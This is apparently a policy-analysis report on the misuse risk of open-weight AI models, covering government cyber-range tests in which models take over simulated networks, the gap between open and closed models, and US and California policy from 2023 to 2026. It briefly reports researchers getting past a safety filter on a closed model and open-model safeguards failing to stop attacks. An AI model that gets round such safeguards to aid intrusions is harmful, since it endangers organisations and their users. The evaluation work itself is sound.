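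On a set of small exercises in exploiting flawed programs, the open-weight model Llama 3 405B scored more than a fifth higher than GPT-4 Turbo, a closed model. But Wan and colleagues did not consider either model's performance a breakthrough.

### The defenders' advantage, as critics saw it in 2024

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models," the paper that proposed the marginal-risk framework, bases its low estimate of cyber risk partly on the fact that programmers used automated tools to find security flaws for years before language models existed. Fuzzers, for example, feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see which ones make it crash. Attackers use them too, but a software company can run them first and fix the flaws it finds. Companies also pay outsiders to report flaws, which gives people who find one a reason not to sell it to criminals.

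Kapoor and colleagues expected language models to follow this pattern. Researchers had already used them to extend a popular fuzzing service, and Google was using them to explain malicious files. Kapoor and colleagues argued that fast automated analysis favours defenders because defenders have better access to their own systems. In early 2024, the group knew of no evidence that criminals had used an open model to automate the search for flaws.

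They also doubted that a closed model would be much safer for this purpose. Looking for flaws in a program is usually legitimate work, and an AI developer that monitors its users can't easily tell a company checking its own code from a criminal checking someone else's.

Kapoor and colleagues stated that their conclusion depended on three assumptions: defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools, defenders would invest in using them, and better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. By 2026, models had improved so much that all three assumptions were in doubt.

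### Watching a model carry out the attack

Cyber ability is much easier to test than biological ability because the model can attempt the actual task. Researchers can build a private network and let a model attack it without harming anyone, whereas no ethical study can ask someone to make a pandemic virus. A computer can check whether the attack worked, and researchers can repeat it many times. Thomas Ptacek, a former vulnerability researcher quoted by Willison (2026), thinks the same features make finding flaws unusually well suited to language models, which can try something, see the response and try again.

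Testing whether an AI agent can take over a network removes some of the doubts about construct validity, because an agent that succeeds has carried out the attack itself. Researchers may not need to measure a novice's skills.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, runs attacks of this kind on simulated company networks called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 computers and requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

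The Last Ones contains a route that its designers deliberately left open. AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a better-protected network with no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported in December that both OpenAI models had taken control of the network in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra took control in all 12 attempts, and its fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50.

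Rohlf's main objection does not apply here, because AISI built the network itself and published no solution for the models to look up. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools. In its tests of the "one-day" problem, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent security fixes for the Firefox browser, and the model turned eight of them into working exploits. Anthropic was testing its own product, but Epoch AI, a research organisation, similarly concluded from several independent benchmarks that the leading models can find flaws in real software and write the code to exploit them.

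Rohlf wrote that there was little evidence that models could exploit complex or novel flaws. That was a reasonable reading in April 2024, but it is no longer true of the best closed models.

The simulations still leave out a lot. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's own caveats. Zero Energy had automated protection but no human defenders to notice an intruder, and one of Windows' main protections was turned off because it did not work well in the simulation. A mistake in the network's set-up also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and it did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Even someone with an agent this capable would still need to choose a target, reach its network and avoid getting caught.

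AISI nevertheless described the result as a lower bound, since a better agent, a larger budget or human guidance could have improved it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the network's design, called the result a significant step up, but not proof that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

### How far behind are the open models?

Neither of the models that solved Zero Energy is open. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares the best open models with earlier closed ones and measures the gap between their release dates. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks it matched a model released nearly seven months earlier.

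AISI therefore put the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The estimate for long attacks is less certain because AISI has fewer cyber ranges than short tasks. A later analysis by the research organisation Epoch AI, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a similar gap for Z.AI's next model, GLM-5.3.

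In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) first appeared on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's own deadline for publishing the weights. It found that Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2 but well behind the best closed models. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 got to step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models.

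The two institutes also used ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 recent flaws in part of the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 made progress on many of them but never reached the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker chooses. The most capable models did this on an average of 20 of the 41. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also found that Kimi K3 clearly improved on GLM-5.2 but had no verified successes on the hardest set of tasks.

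| Test | Best closed result | Best open result |
|---|---|---|
| 15 known flaws with descriptions (April 2024) | 13 exploited | None exploited |
| ExploitBench, full control (July 2026) | 20 of 41 on average | 0 of 41 |
| The Last Ones, completed attacks (July 2026) | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Zero Energy, completed attacks (December 2026) | 12 of 12 | No result published |

Kimi K3 succeeded in one of its ten attempts at The Last Ones. This shows that a model anyone can now download is able to take over a small, weakly defended network once someone has given it initial access. But with so few attempts, the 95 percent confidence interval for its success rate runs from less than 1 percent to about 45 percent, so the test gives little information about how reliably it could do this.

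The success also shows that "months behind" depends on the measure. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones about three months after Mythos Preview first did, which is less than AISI's estimated gap, but it was much further behind in reliability.

The evaluation probably understates what an attacker could get from Kimi K3. The institutes ran a hosted copy of the model and do not report training it further to improve its hacking. They also tested the closed models with their safeguards off, which exaggerates those models' advantage for an attacker who would have to get past the safeguards. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

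GPT-6 Astra was released in September 2026. If the gap of 4 to 7 months held, an equally capable open model would appear between January and April 2027. AISI warns against this kind of prediction because it measured the gap before any open model had matched the large jump in ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April, and that jump may be harder to copy.

Open models are also cheaper to run. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed models it used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro was also less capable on these attacks, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one attempt with a closed model, and so would not need a high success rate on each attempt.

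### Who gains more, attackers or defenders?

Evidence that models can carry out attacks does not show who will benefit from the models. A model that can find a flaw for a criminal can also find it for the company that wrote the program, and the company can then fix it for everyone. Pathogens are different, because people's vulnerability to them can't be removed with a software update. The historical argument by Kapoor and colleagues is therefore still worth taking seriously, even though their estimate of the risk is out of date now that models are more capable.

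Much of the risk depends on how quickly attackers exploit a flaw and how quickly customers install the fix. When a company publishes a fix, attackers can study it to find the flaw, then attack customers who have not installed it. Anthropic cites a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant in which attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 such flaws. Suppose half of the remaining vulnerable systems get the fix every 30 days. An attacker who needs 30 days to write an exploit will find 50 percent of systems still vulnerable, but one who needs two days will find about 95 percent. If defenders also sped up, so that half of the remaining systems got the fix every two days, the second figure would fall to 50 percent.

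AI can help attackers and defenders equally at finding flaws and still favour attackers for a while, because defenders must also install fixes, which takes testing, scheduling and dealing with old equipment. Mythos Preview's results with Firefox suggest that writing exploits has already become much faster, but nobody has shown that organisations in general now install fixes faster too.

AISI describes the delay before open models catch up as a preparation period, when defenders can use the best closed models before attackers have something similar without safeguards. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, told Platformer in April 2026 that the delay would last only about six months (*Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*). Defenders can use this time as AISI describes only if they have access to those closed models.

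In June, Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer after the US government barred foreign nationals from using them. Stamos organised an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. It had over 40 signatories within two days, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), and Fortune (2026) later counted about 100, including some academics and staff of Nvidia, Google and Sophos. The letter argued that the order hurt defenders more than attackers, and that Mythos-class models were very good, but not uniquely good, at finding and exploiting flaws.

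Stamos explained the reasoning in an interview, Hendrix's *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban* (2026). Amazon researchers had found a way past a filter meant to stop Fable from doing harmful security work. He said they had used it only to find individual flaws and write small demonstrations, which other public models, including Chinese ones, would do without a bypass. They had not got Fable to search a huge program for hours and combine what it found into a complete attack, which is what Mythos does best.

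This marginal-risk argument is a good one for closed models, because if anyone can get the same help elsewhere, blocking one source hurts defenders more than attackers. But the letter is expert opinion and doesn't measure how much either side gains. One critic, in flyingpenguin's *FreeFable Says the Mythos Monster They Sold You Is a Mouse*, complained that many signatories had argued the opposite nine weeks earlier. Stamos's own statements are easier to reconcile, since in June he still thought Mythos was probably the best model for finding flaws and disputed only that the bypass had unlocked anything special.

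The letter did not concern open weights, but its reasoning applies to them. If ordinary closed models already help people find individual flaws, an equally capable open model adds little risk of that kind. The added risk comes from abilities that closed developers restrict, such as producing complete exploits. In July, Kimi K3 did not produce a complete exploit on any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks. Once an open model can, attackers will be able to get complete exploits without bypassing a developer's filter.

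Defenders would also benefit from the same release, as Hugging Face did from open models after its break-in. A government order cannot switch off a model that a hospital runs on its own computers.

Real attacks provide limited guidance. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions separate AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. These attacks show that the danger is real, and they give researchers incidents to study, which biology does not. But the article does not identify the models involved or say whether the attacks would have failed without them. Counts of successful attacks would also leave out attacks that AI helped to prevent.

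The balance will probably differ between organisations. A large software company can pay to have models examine its code every day and can publish a fix within hours. A small hospital whose equipment no longer receives updates can't do much about the flaws a model finds, however good the model is. After the Zero Energy result, the National Cyber Security Centre advised British organisations to take such systems offline and to treat any assessment of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as obsolete.

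## How did the dispute affect policy between 2023 and 2025?

When American officials made their early decisions about open weights, they could draw on the 2023 exercises, the first controlled experiments and the critics' objections. No one had yet published a large laboratory trial or observed an open model taking over a network. Neither the federal government nor California restricted the release of open weights between October 2023 and September 2025. This was largely what the critics wanted, since they had argued that the evidence did not justify heavy restrictions, but they did not necessarily cause it.

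The best evidence that a critique influenced policy is a citation in a policy document, though officials sometimes decide first and look for a citation afterwards. Shared wording is weaker evidence because the phrase may have come from another source. Participants can describe what they submitted and who read it, but they may overestimate their importance. A policy that merely came after a critique may have had other causes.

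### The critics and the Commerce Department

In October 2023, the month of the Llama 2 hackathon study, President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023). It directed the Commerce Department to consult the public about powerful models with "widely available" weights and to recommend policies, but it did not restrict the release of weights. The order defined such models partly by whether they could substantially lower the barrier for "non-experts" to make biological and other weapons, even if the developer had added safeguards. The class exercise and the hackathon had examined the same threat, but only the timing connects them to the order.

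The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency within the department, ran the consultation and published its request for comments, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights*, in February 2024. Kapoor and colleagues released their marginal-risk framework within days. In the accompanying blog post, they noted that the responses would inform NTIA's report and, through it, American policy. They added that the request cited their December 2023 policy brief, so NTIA knew their work before it received any comments.

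NTIA received 332 comments, and its final report quotes 17 commenters in a single endnote to show that people generally agreed with analysing marginal risk. One of these comments came from Rishi Bommasani and others, who asked NTIA to compare open models with closed models and search engines. Meta, Microsoft, GitHub, the US Chamber of Commerce and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security also wanted the agency to focus on marginal risk. The Johns Hopkins center credited Kapoor and colleagues, but it also warned that someone had already retrained Evo, an open biological model, on the protein shells of viruses that infect humans.

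This makes it hard to separate the academics' influence from the industry's. Companies that release open models had a commercial reason to favour a test that few studies could pass, and the academics had carefully set one out. Some of the framework's authors worked for those companies. But the endnote also quotes consumer and civil liberties groups, which had less to gain.

### NTIA's stricter test

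NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, published on 30 July 2024, cites the framework paper and adopts its central idea, marginal risk. It sets three conditions for marginal risk: the risk must be greater than that of closed models, that of older technologies and smaller AI models, and that of the open models already available.

Kapoor and colleagues had let the analyst choose the reference point, but NTIA set a much stricter test, counting a risk as marginal only if it met all three conditions. Under NTIA's test, only the new model's 2-point gain over an older open model would count in the hypothetical trial described earlier, not its 20-point gain over web search. NTIA said the comparison with existing open models mattered most for policies that would restrict weights, but those were the policies at issue. It also warned that the existence of one unsafe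 model did not justify releasing another.

The notes on public safety in NTIA's report cite RAND's experiment four times but do not cite the class exercise, the hackathon or OpenAI's experiment with GPT-4. The class exercise may still have had an indirect effect, because NTIA cites *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, an essay that relied on the exercise, for the argument that open weights could help people make weapons.

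NTIA was inconsistent about what the evidence showed. It wrote that it "remains unclear" how the weapons information from open models compares with what people can get from closed models or search engines, and cited RAND. Shortly afterwards it wrote that "No current models, proprietary or widely available, offer uplift on these tasks" compared with the internet. The endnote to that sentence cites no uplift study, only a possible counterexample, the protein-folding program AlphaFold. RAND's researchers had warned against reading their null result to mean that models offer no uplift.

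NTIA called the marginal risk of cyberattacks unclear. It said hackers might not bother to update their methods, citing Kapoor and colleagues. It also suggested that fine-tuned open models could help attackers, citing Fang and colleagues' test of known software flaws, although every open model in that test had failed.

NTIA concluded that the evidence was insufficient either to justify restrictions at that time or to rule them out permanently. Its main recommendation was that the government should not restrict open weights for the moment, but should collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if the marginal risks substantially outweighed the benefits. It wanted the government to track the "policymaking runway", the time between a new ability appearing in a closed model and in an open one, and to require audits of some closed models where it had the authority. NTIA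 admitted that evidence of a serious risk might appear only after a model had been released.

In an appendix, NTIA sketched how a threshold for weapons might work. Officials would ask how much expertise a person needed to make a weapon with the model's help, and how easily they could get the materials. If someone with a specialised master's degree could do it with materials from a supplier that faced no legal restrictions, the government should consider restricting either the models or the materials. This follows the critics' advice to look beyond the model. But NTIA suggested starting the evidence-gathering with red-teaming, in which experts would judge how much the model helped. It did not ask for a control group, so a future government that followed the template could have repeated the problem that started the dispute.

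NTIA (2024) announced the report in warmer terms, as "embracing openness" while calling for active monitoring. It had reasons to favour openness besides the lack of evidence. The report discusses innovation, competition and free speech, and notes that restrictions would achieve little if other countries did not adopt them. It also describes its approach as following longstanding American policies favouring wide access to digital technology.

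### SB 1047 already had a baseline

In California, state senator Scott Wiener proposed binding rules in a 2024 bill, SB 1047. As amended, the bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million. According to the unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, developers would have had to test whether a model could enable mass casualties or comparable harm, including after someone had modified it. They would also have needed outside auditors and could not have released a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of such harm.

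Some critics of the misuse studies wanted lawmakers to consider what a model added to existing tools, and the California bill included such a test from an early stage. The state's Senate Judiciary Committee described an early version as covering harms "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". A later version instead excluded harms caused by information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. According to the section-by-section summary, the bill "only includes marginal risks", and not weapons recipes that are easy to find on Google.

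The phrase "marginal risks" probably came from the debate over open models, but the idea was already in the bill. The exclusion was also narrower than the summary suggests. A commenter on *My takes on SB 1047*, a LessWrong post, pointed out that a developer could still be liable for supplying public information if an ordinary person could not have obtained it. A protocol in a specialist journal might be an example. According to the summary, a judge would also often ask whether the attacker could have caused the harm anyway, so the court would in effect be estimating a baseline after a disaster, without a control group.

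The most important amendment instead came from a request by Anthropic, according to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill*. The change would let the attorney general sue only once a critical harm had occurred or was imminent. The earlier version would have let the state sue over negligent safety practices before any harm.

### The letters against the bill

Opponents mostly argued about the bill's effects on innovation and research. According to CalChamber (2024), a business lobby that also opposed the bill, Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned that the restrictions would be a "death knell" for academic AI. She argued that students and researchers depend on open models. An industry coalition argued in a letter published by CCIA (2024), a technology trade association, that developers would stop releasing large models openly if they were liable for other people's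 misuse.

The argument about liability was stronger than another common complaint that a compulsory "kill switch" would let developers turn off models on which others relied. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) had explained in June that developers would only have to be able to shut down copies they controlled. But a developer that published its weights could still have been responsible for a modified copy, which could plausibly have discouraged release.

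Zoe Lofgren, who represents San Jose and is the senior Democrat on the House science committee, gave the clearest citation of the critics. In a letter to Wiener on 7 August (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024), she wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties or harmful weapons from advanced models, and cited Kapoor and colleagues' framework paper. On whether the danger of open models might justify the bill's precautions, she wrote that "current evidence suggests otherwise", relying on NTIA's report, published eight days earlier.

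Lofgren's first statement is defensible if it means only that researchers had little evidence. The second goes further than her source. NTIA had found too little evidence to support restrictions or to rule them out, and it had not found that precautions were unnecessary. Lofgren also complained that reliable tests for dangerous abilities did not yet exist. That is a reasonable objection to liability based on such tests, but the lack of tests also makes it harder to conclude that the risk is low.

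Lofgren and seven other House members wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom on 15 August, according to a letter from the House Science Committee Democrats to the Assembly's Speaker. GovTech's *Congressional Democrats Urge Veto of California AI Bill* reported that their arguments appeared to echo those of technology companies that make open models. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* cites Lofgren's letter to Wiener, so her account of the evidence also reached the governor through a lobbying group.

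Other opponents did not use the critics' work. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), signed by eight business groups and think tanks, called the harms "entirely theoretical" because nobody had yet used such a model to cause mass casualties. It cited no uplift study. The research it cited concluded that language models pose no existential threat because they cannot learn new skills independently. Even if correct, that conclusion has little bearing on whether a person could misuse information a model can already provide.

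### What Newsom meant by evidence

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he wrote that a state law "must be based on empirical evidence and science". He named no study and did not mention open models. He also rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, and said California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

His main objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, while a large model doing something harmless would face strict rules. A legislator could take this as a reason to regulate more models, including many smaller open ones. His objection differs from the marginal-risk argument, which concerns how much risk a model adds beyond that of existing tools.

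One phrase does suggest a connection with Lofgren. She had told Wiener that she supported rules "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", and Newsom used the same eight words to describe the work of the federal AI Safety Institute. He could have taken them from her letters or from another source they shared. Either way, the match shows at most that he or his staff had absorbed her general language about evidence, not that anyone in his office had read the misuse studies or the critiques.

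In a statement from his California Senate District 11 office, Wiener denied that the bill lacked an empirical basis. Lofgren praised the veto in *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024) and repeated that rules on AI risk should rest on "empirical data". *California's SB 53 Passes the Legislature*, a newsletter published a year later, attributed the veto to industry lobbying and pressure from national Democratic leaders. The letters show that both groups applied pressure, but not how much it affected Newsom's decision.

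### An export rule that exempted open weights

In January 2025, the last month of Biden's presidency, the Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule on exports of advanced chips and AI models. It required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but left published weights uncontrolled. It also exempted closed models less capable than the best open one, since people abroad could download the better open model. The department judged that, for the time being, the benefits of open models outweighed their risks.

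This reasoning resembles NTIA's comparison with models already available, and both agencies were part of the Commerce Department. But American export controls generally do not apply to published information, so officials had a legal reason for the exemption that did not depend on any study. Requiring a license for foreigners to access a file that anyone could download would also have made little sense.

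The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that President Trump's administration rescinded the 2023 executive order on 20 January 2025. In May, the administration announced that it would also rescind the export rule, which it said would burden companies and damage relations with other countries. NTIA had advised the government to avoid restrictions while it built up its ability to monitor the risks. The new administration kept to the advice against restrictions, but it cancelled the order under which NTIA had written its report.

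### From an expert report to SB 53

When he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom also announced that Li and other experts would help California develop an "empirical, science-based trajectory analysis" of the most advanced models, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Li led the resulting working group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. The group published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, on 17 June 2025.

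The critics had a direct role this time. Bommasani was one of the report's lead writers, and Daniel Ho and Percy Liang, who had worked on the marginal-risk framework with him, also contributed. Yet the group recommended that, rather than wait for more evidence, policymakers consider modelling, simulations and the history of other technologies, as well as harms that had already occurred. It also found that evidence of models helping novices with biological and other weapons had grown since its draft in March, citing the companies' own reports. Those reports have the weaknesses described earlier, including missing baselines, but the group wanted more disclosure partly because outsiders could not check the reports.

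Senator Scott Wiener's office summarised the approach as "trust, but verify" and said that his next bill, SB 53, drew on the group's recommendations. SB 53 required large developers to publish their safety procedures and risk assessments and to report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It did not stop anyone from publishing weights. Newsom signed it in September 2025.

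The dispute over evidence also came up when legislators considered SB 53. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged that critics thought the evidence was too limited to justify regulation. It responded by quoting the *International AI Safety Report* on the dilemma that acting early may prove unnecessary, but waiting may leave people unprotected. The committee was more willing than Lofgren had been to accept uncertainty as a reason for some regulation, though it was also considering a milder bill.

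An analysis by the California Legislature lists amendments to SB 53 that dropped independent audits, which would have been required from 2030, and added an exemption for publicly available information. The text in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) excludes from "catastrophic risk" any risk from information that the public can already get "in a substantially similar form" from a source "other than a foundation model".

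The exemption incorporates part of the critics' case, because repeating what is already on the web does not count as creating a catastrophic risk. But its last few words exclude other AI models from the baseline, so a developer cannot use it by showing that a rival's open model already gives the same answer. This exclusion avoids the "slippery slope" of comparing each release with the one before.

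The words "substantially similar form" also allow for Gopal and colleagues' argument that language models gather scattered technical material and make it easier to use. If a chatbot turned 20 papers into a clear plan, the plan might not count as information that was already public in a similar form. Wiener and his colleagues could have written the clause this way without accepting the hackathon's results, and nothing in it shows that they had the hackathon in mind.

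### The AI Action Plan

In July 2025, between California's expert report and SB 53, the Trump administration published *America's AI Action Plan*. The plan encouraged open-weight models and left developers to decide whether to release weights. The administration argued that open models help start-ups, businesses and researchers, and that they have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards. It wanted the leading open models to be "founded on American values".

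The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported open-weight models mainly on grounds of competition, especially with China, where DeepSeek had released R1 in January. It did not claim that better experiments had ruled out biological risk from open models. It also recommended that the government evaluate advanced models for national security risks and that federally funded institutions buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. DNA screening fits the call by Peppin and colleagues and other critics to examine every step of an attack. But Soice and colleagues, whose exercise the critics attacked, had also recommended screening in 2023, so its inclusion in the plan is poor evidence that the critics had persuaded anyone.

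### How much did the critics change?

The table grades the evidence that academic critics influenced each document and gives what seems the strongest alternative explanation.

| Policy document | Evidence of the critics' influence | Strongest alternative explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, October 2023 | Timing alone | Officials already worried about AI and weapons but wanted advice |
| NTIA report, July 2024 | Direct citation and participants' accounts | Companies asked for the same test, and American policy already favoured openness |
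| SB 1047's exclusion for public information | Borrowed wording in a summary | An early version already compared harm with and without the model |
| SB 1047 veto, September 2024 | Possible borrowed wording, by way of Lofgren | Lobbying and concern for innovation |
| Export rule, January 2025 | Similar reasoning and timing | Export controls generally exempt published information |
| California expert report, June 2025 | Critics helped to write it | Newsom needed an alternative after his veto |
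| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Timing alone | Competition with China |
| SB 53, September 2025 | Wiener's office credited the expert report | Legislators wanted a bill that Newsom would sign |

The critics most clearly influenced how officials assessed risk. NTIA adopted marginal risk as its method, and both sides of the SB 1047 debate had to say what a model added to public information. Lobbying alone does not explain this well, because NTIA could have rejected restrictions to protect innovation without developing a three-part test.

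Whether the critics changed the outcome is much less clear. The federal government had no rule against releasing weights when the argument began, and officials of both parties wanted American companies to stay ahead. If the hackathon had included a control group and found a large benefit from Llama 2, NTIA would have found it harder to write that no model offered uplift. Newsom might still have objected to a law based on model size, and the Trump administration would still have been concerned about China.

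Concern for innovation is the explanation that fits the most cases, since it appears in NTIA's report, the letters against SB 1047, the veto message and the AI Action Plan. Competition with China explains the 2025 plan better than it explains Newsom's 2024 veto. Lobbying affected SB 1047, as Anthropic's amendment shows, but companies wanted different things, and Anthropic later endorsed SB 53.

### Did officials mistake missing evidence for low risk?

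Supporters of precaution complain that policymakers treated uncertainty about the risk as a sign that there was little to worry about. Their complaint is close to Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell's objection to demanding a high standard of evidence. NTIA made this mistake when it wrote that no current model offered uplift, which the available experiments could not establish. Lofgren made it by presenting an inconclusive report as evidence against precautions, and NetChoice by treating the lack of a past catastrophe as showing that the danger was only theoretical.

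The critics are partly responsible for this reading. In their blog post, Kapoor and colleagues described the null results from RAND and OpenAI as "in stark contrast" to the hackathon's claims, and a legislative aide could easily conclude that two good studies had refuted a bad one. But the same post warned that the marginal risk might not stay low.

The complaint is less fair to NTIA's main recommendation. A government can decline to restrict something because it does not know enough, without believing that it is safe. NTIA did not hide its uncertainty in that recommendation. It kept the option of restrictions open and asked for research that might justify them. Someone who thinks a pandemic would be much worse than a delayed model release can reasonably object to that choice, but that disagreement is about what to do under uncertainty.

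Newsom is also a poor example of the mistake. He accepted that the danger might be real and said the state should act before a catastrophe, but the only alternative safeguards in his veto message were existing work and a promise of more. Wiener complained that the veto left the most powerful AI companies with no binding restrictions from American policymakers.

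## What restrictions on open models were considered in 2026, and on what evidence?

Early American disputes about open weights mostly concerned models from American companies, such as Meta's Llama. The argument resumed in July 2026 over a Chinese model, and this time officials talked more about stolen technology than about biological weapons.

### Kimi K3 and the two letters

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and published its weights on 27 July. According to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*, it has 2.8 trillion parameters, scored near the top of industry benchmarks and cost far less to use than comparable American models. Its timing also added to its appeal. According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, the government's June order had kept Anthropic's Fable 5 offline until 1 July, and nobody can switch off a model that a business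 runs on its own computers.

Officials accused Moonshot of distillation, saying it had trained Kimi K3 on Fable 5's answers without permission. Moonshot denied it, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert judged from the dates that Fable 5 had probably not influenced Kimi K3. Officials nevertheless suggested sanctions, an emergency declaration restricting business with Chinese models, a ban on using them in government systems, and mandatory disclosure.

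Some of these ideas were older than Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* cites Axios reporting that the Commerce Department had drafted rules on Chinese open models by summer 2025, but that advisers who wanted lighter regulation blocked them. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* summarises a New York Times report that by late July 2026 the White House preferred bans on particular models to a blanket ban.

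Two groups of companies objected to a ban. On 22 July, the start-up accelerator Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies wrote that it would raise American start-ups' costs while their foreign competitors kept access. They cited a survey in which nearly half of responding founders used open-weight models in their products, according to an article for the Atlantic Council.

Two days later, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organisations signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions* counted 77 signatories by the end of the month. They included OpenAI and Google, which had at first abstained, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

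Dario Amodei replied on 27 July in a statement on Anthropic's website. He denied that his company had ever sought a ban on open weights, and argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He supported tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing.

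On China, he worried mainly that an authoritarian state might build more powerful AI than the United States, and he said that whether the weights were public was irrelevant to that danger. Much of his case for restricting Chinese developers therefore does not depend on the misuse studies. This may explain how he could deny wanting a ban while the New York Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models.

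### Neither banned nor tested

On 4 August, the White House told leading AI companies that its new safety framework would not cover open-weight models. Under the framework, developers can volunteer their closed models for government review before release. A Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, called the decision a setback for Amodei. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the unpublished text disclaims any restriction on open models after release.

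Closed models therefore faced more official scrutiny than open ones, although safeguards are easier to remove from open models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed to fear a closed-AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, thought the exclusion might unintentionally help Chinese open-source companies.

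In the autumn, officials and legislators looked for ways to reduce American reliance on Chinese models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) described legislation to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. In November, Reuters reported in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) that officials were considering a disclosure rule because it would discourage US firms from using Chinese AI without imposing a new restriction. It also reported that officials had so far not punished Chinese AI companies.

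Two days later, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models. They recommended building an American alternative and warned that the risks were growing and that ordinary evaluations might miss some of them. In *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, Uren (2026) called this warning "a bit handwavy", since any AI system may have flaws that are hard to detect. He thought the bigger risk was commercial. In August, 60 percent of American requests on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models could cost up to 30 times as much per unit of text.

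The main restriction the government did adopt applied to computing power. On 16 November it issued rules on remote access to advanced American chips, according to the Associated Press's *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI* (2026). The rules cover certain overseas data centres that provide large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reported that by early December Z.AI's next model, GLM-5.5, was behind schedule and might not appear until 2027. Someone familiar with Moonshot's operations said the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to over a year if the company lost all its overseas computing.

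China may restrict its own open models more directly. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes draft Chinese rules on exports of advanced AI. The reported thresholds include 10²⁶ computing operations, two trillion parameters and a place among the world's top ten models on relevant leaderboards. None of the reported thresholds measures whether a model helps anyone cause harm. Kimi K3 exceeds the parameter threshold. The public could comment until 15 November, and the final rules will determine which transfers need a licence.

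### Evidence in the July arguments

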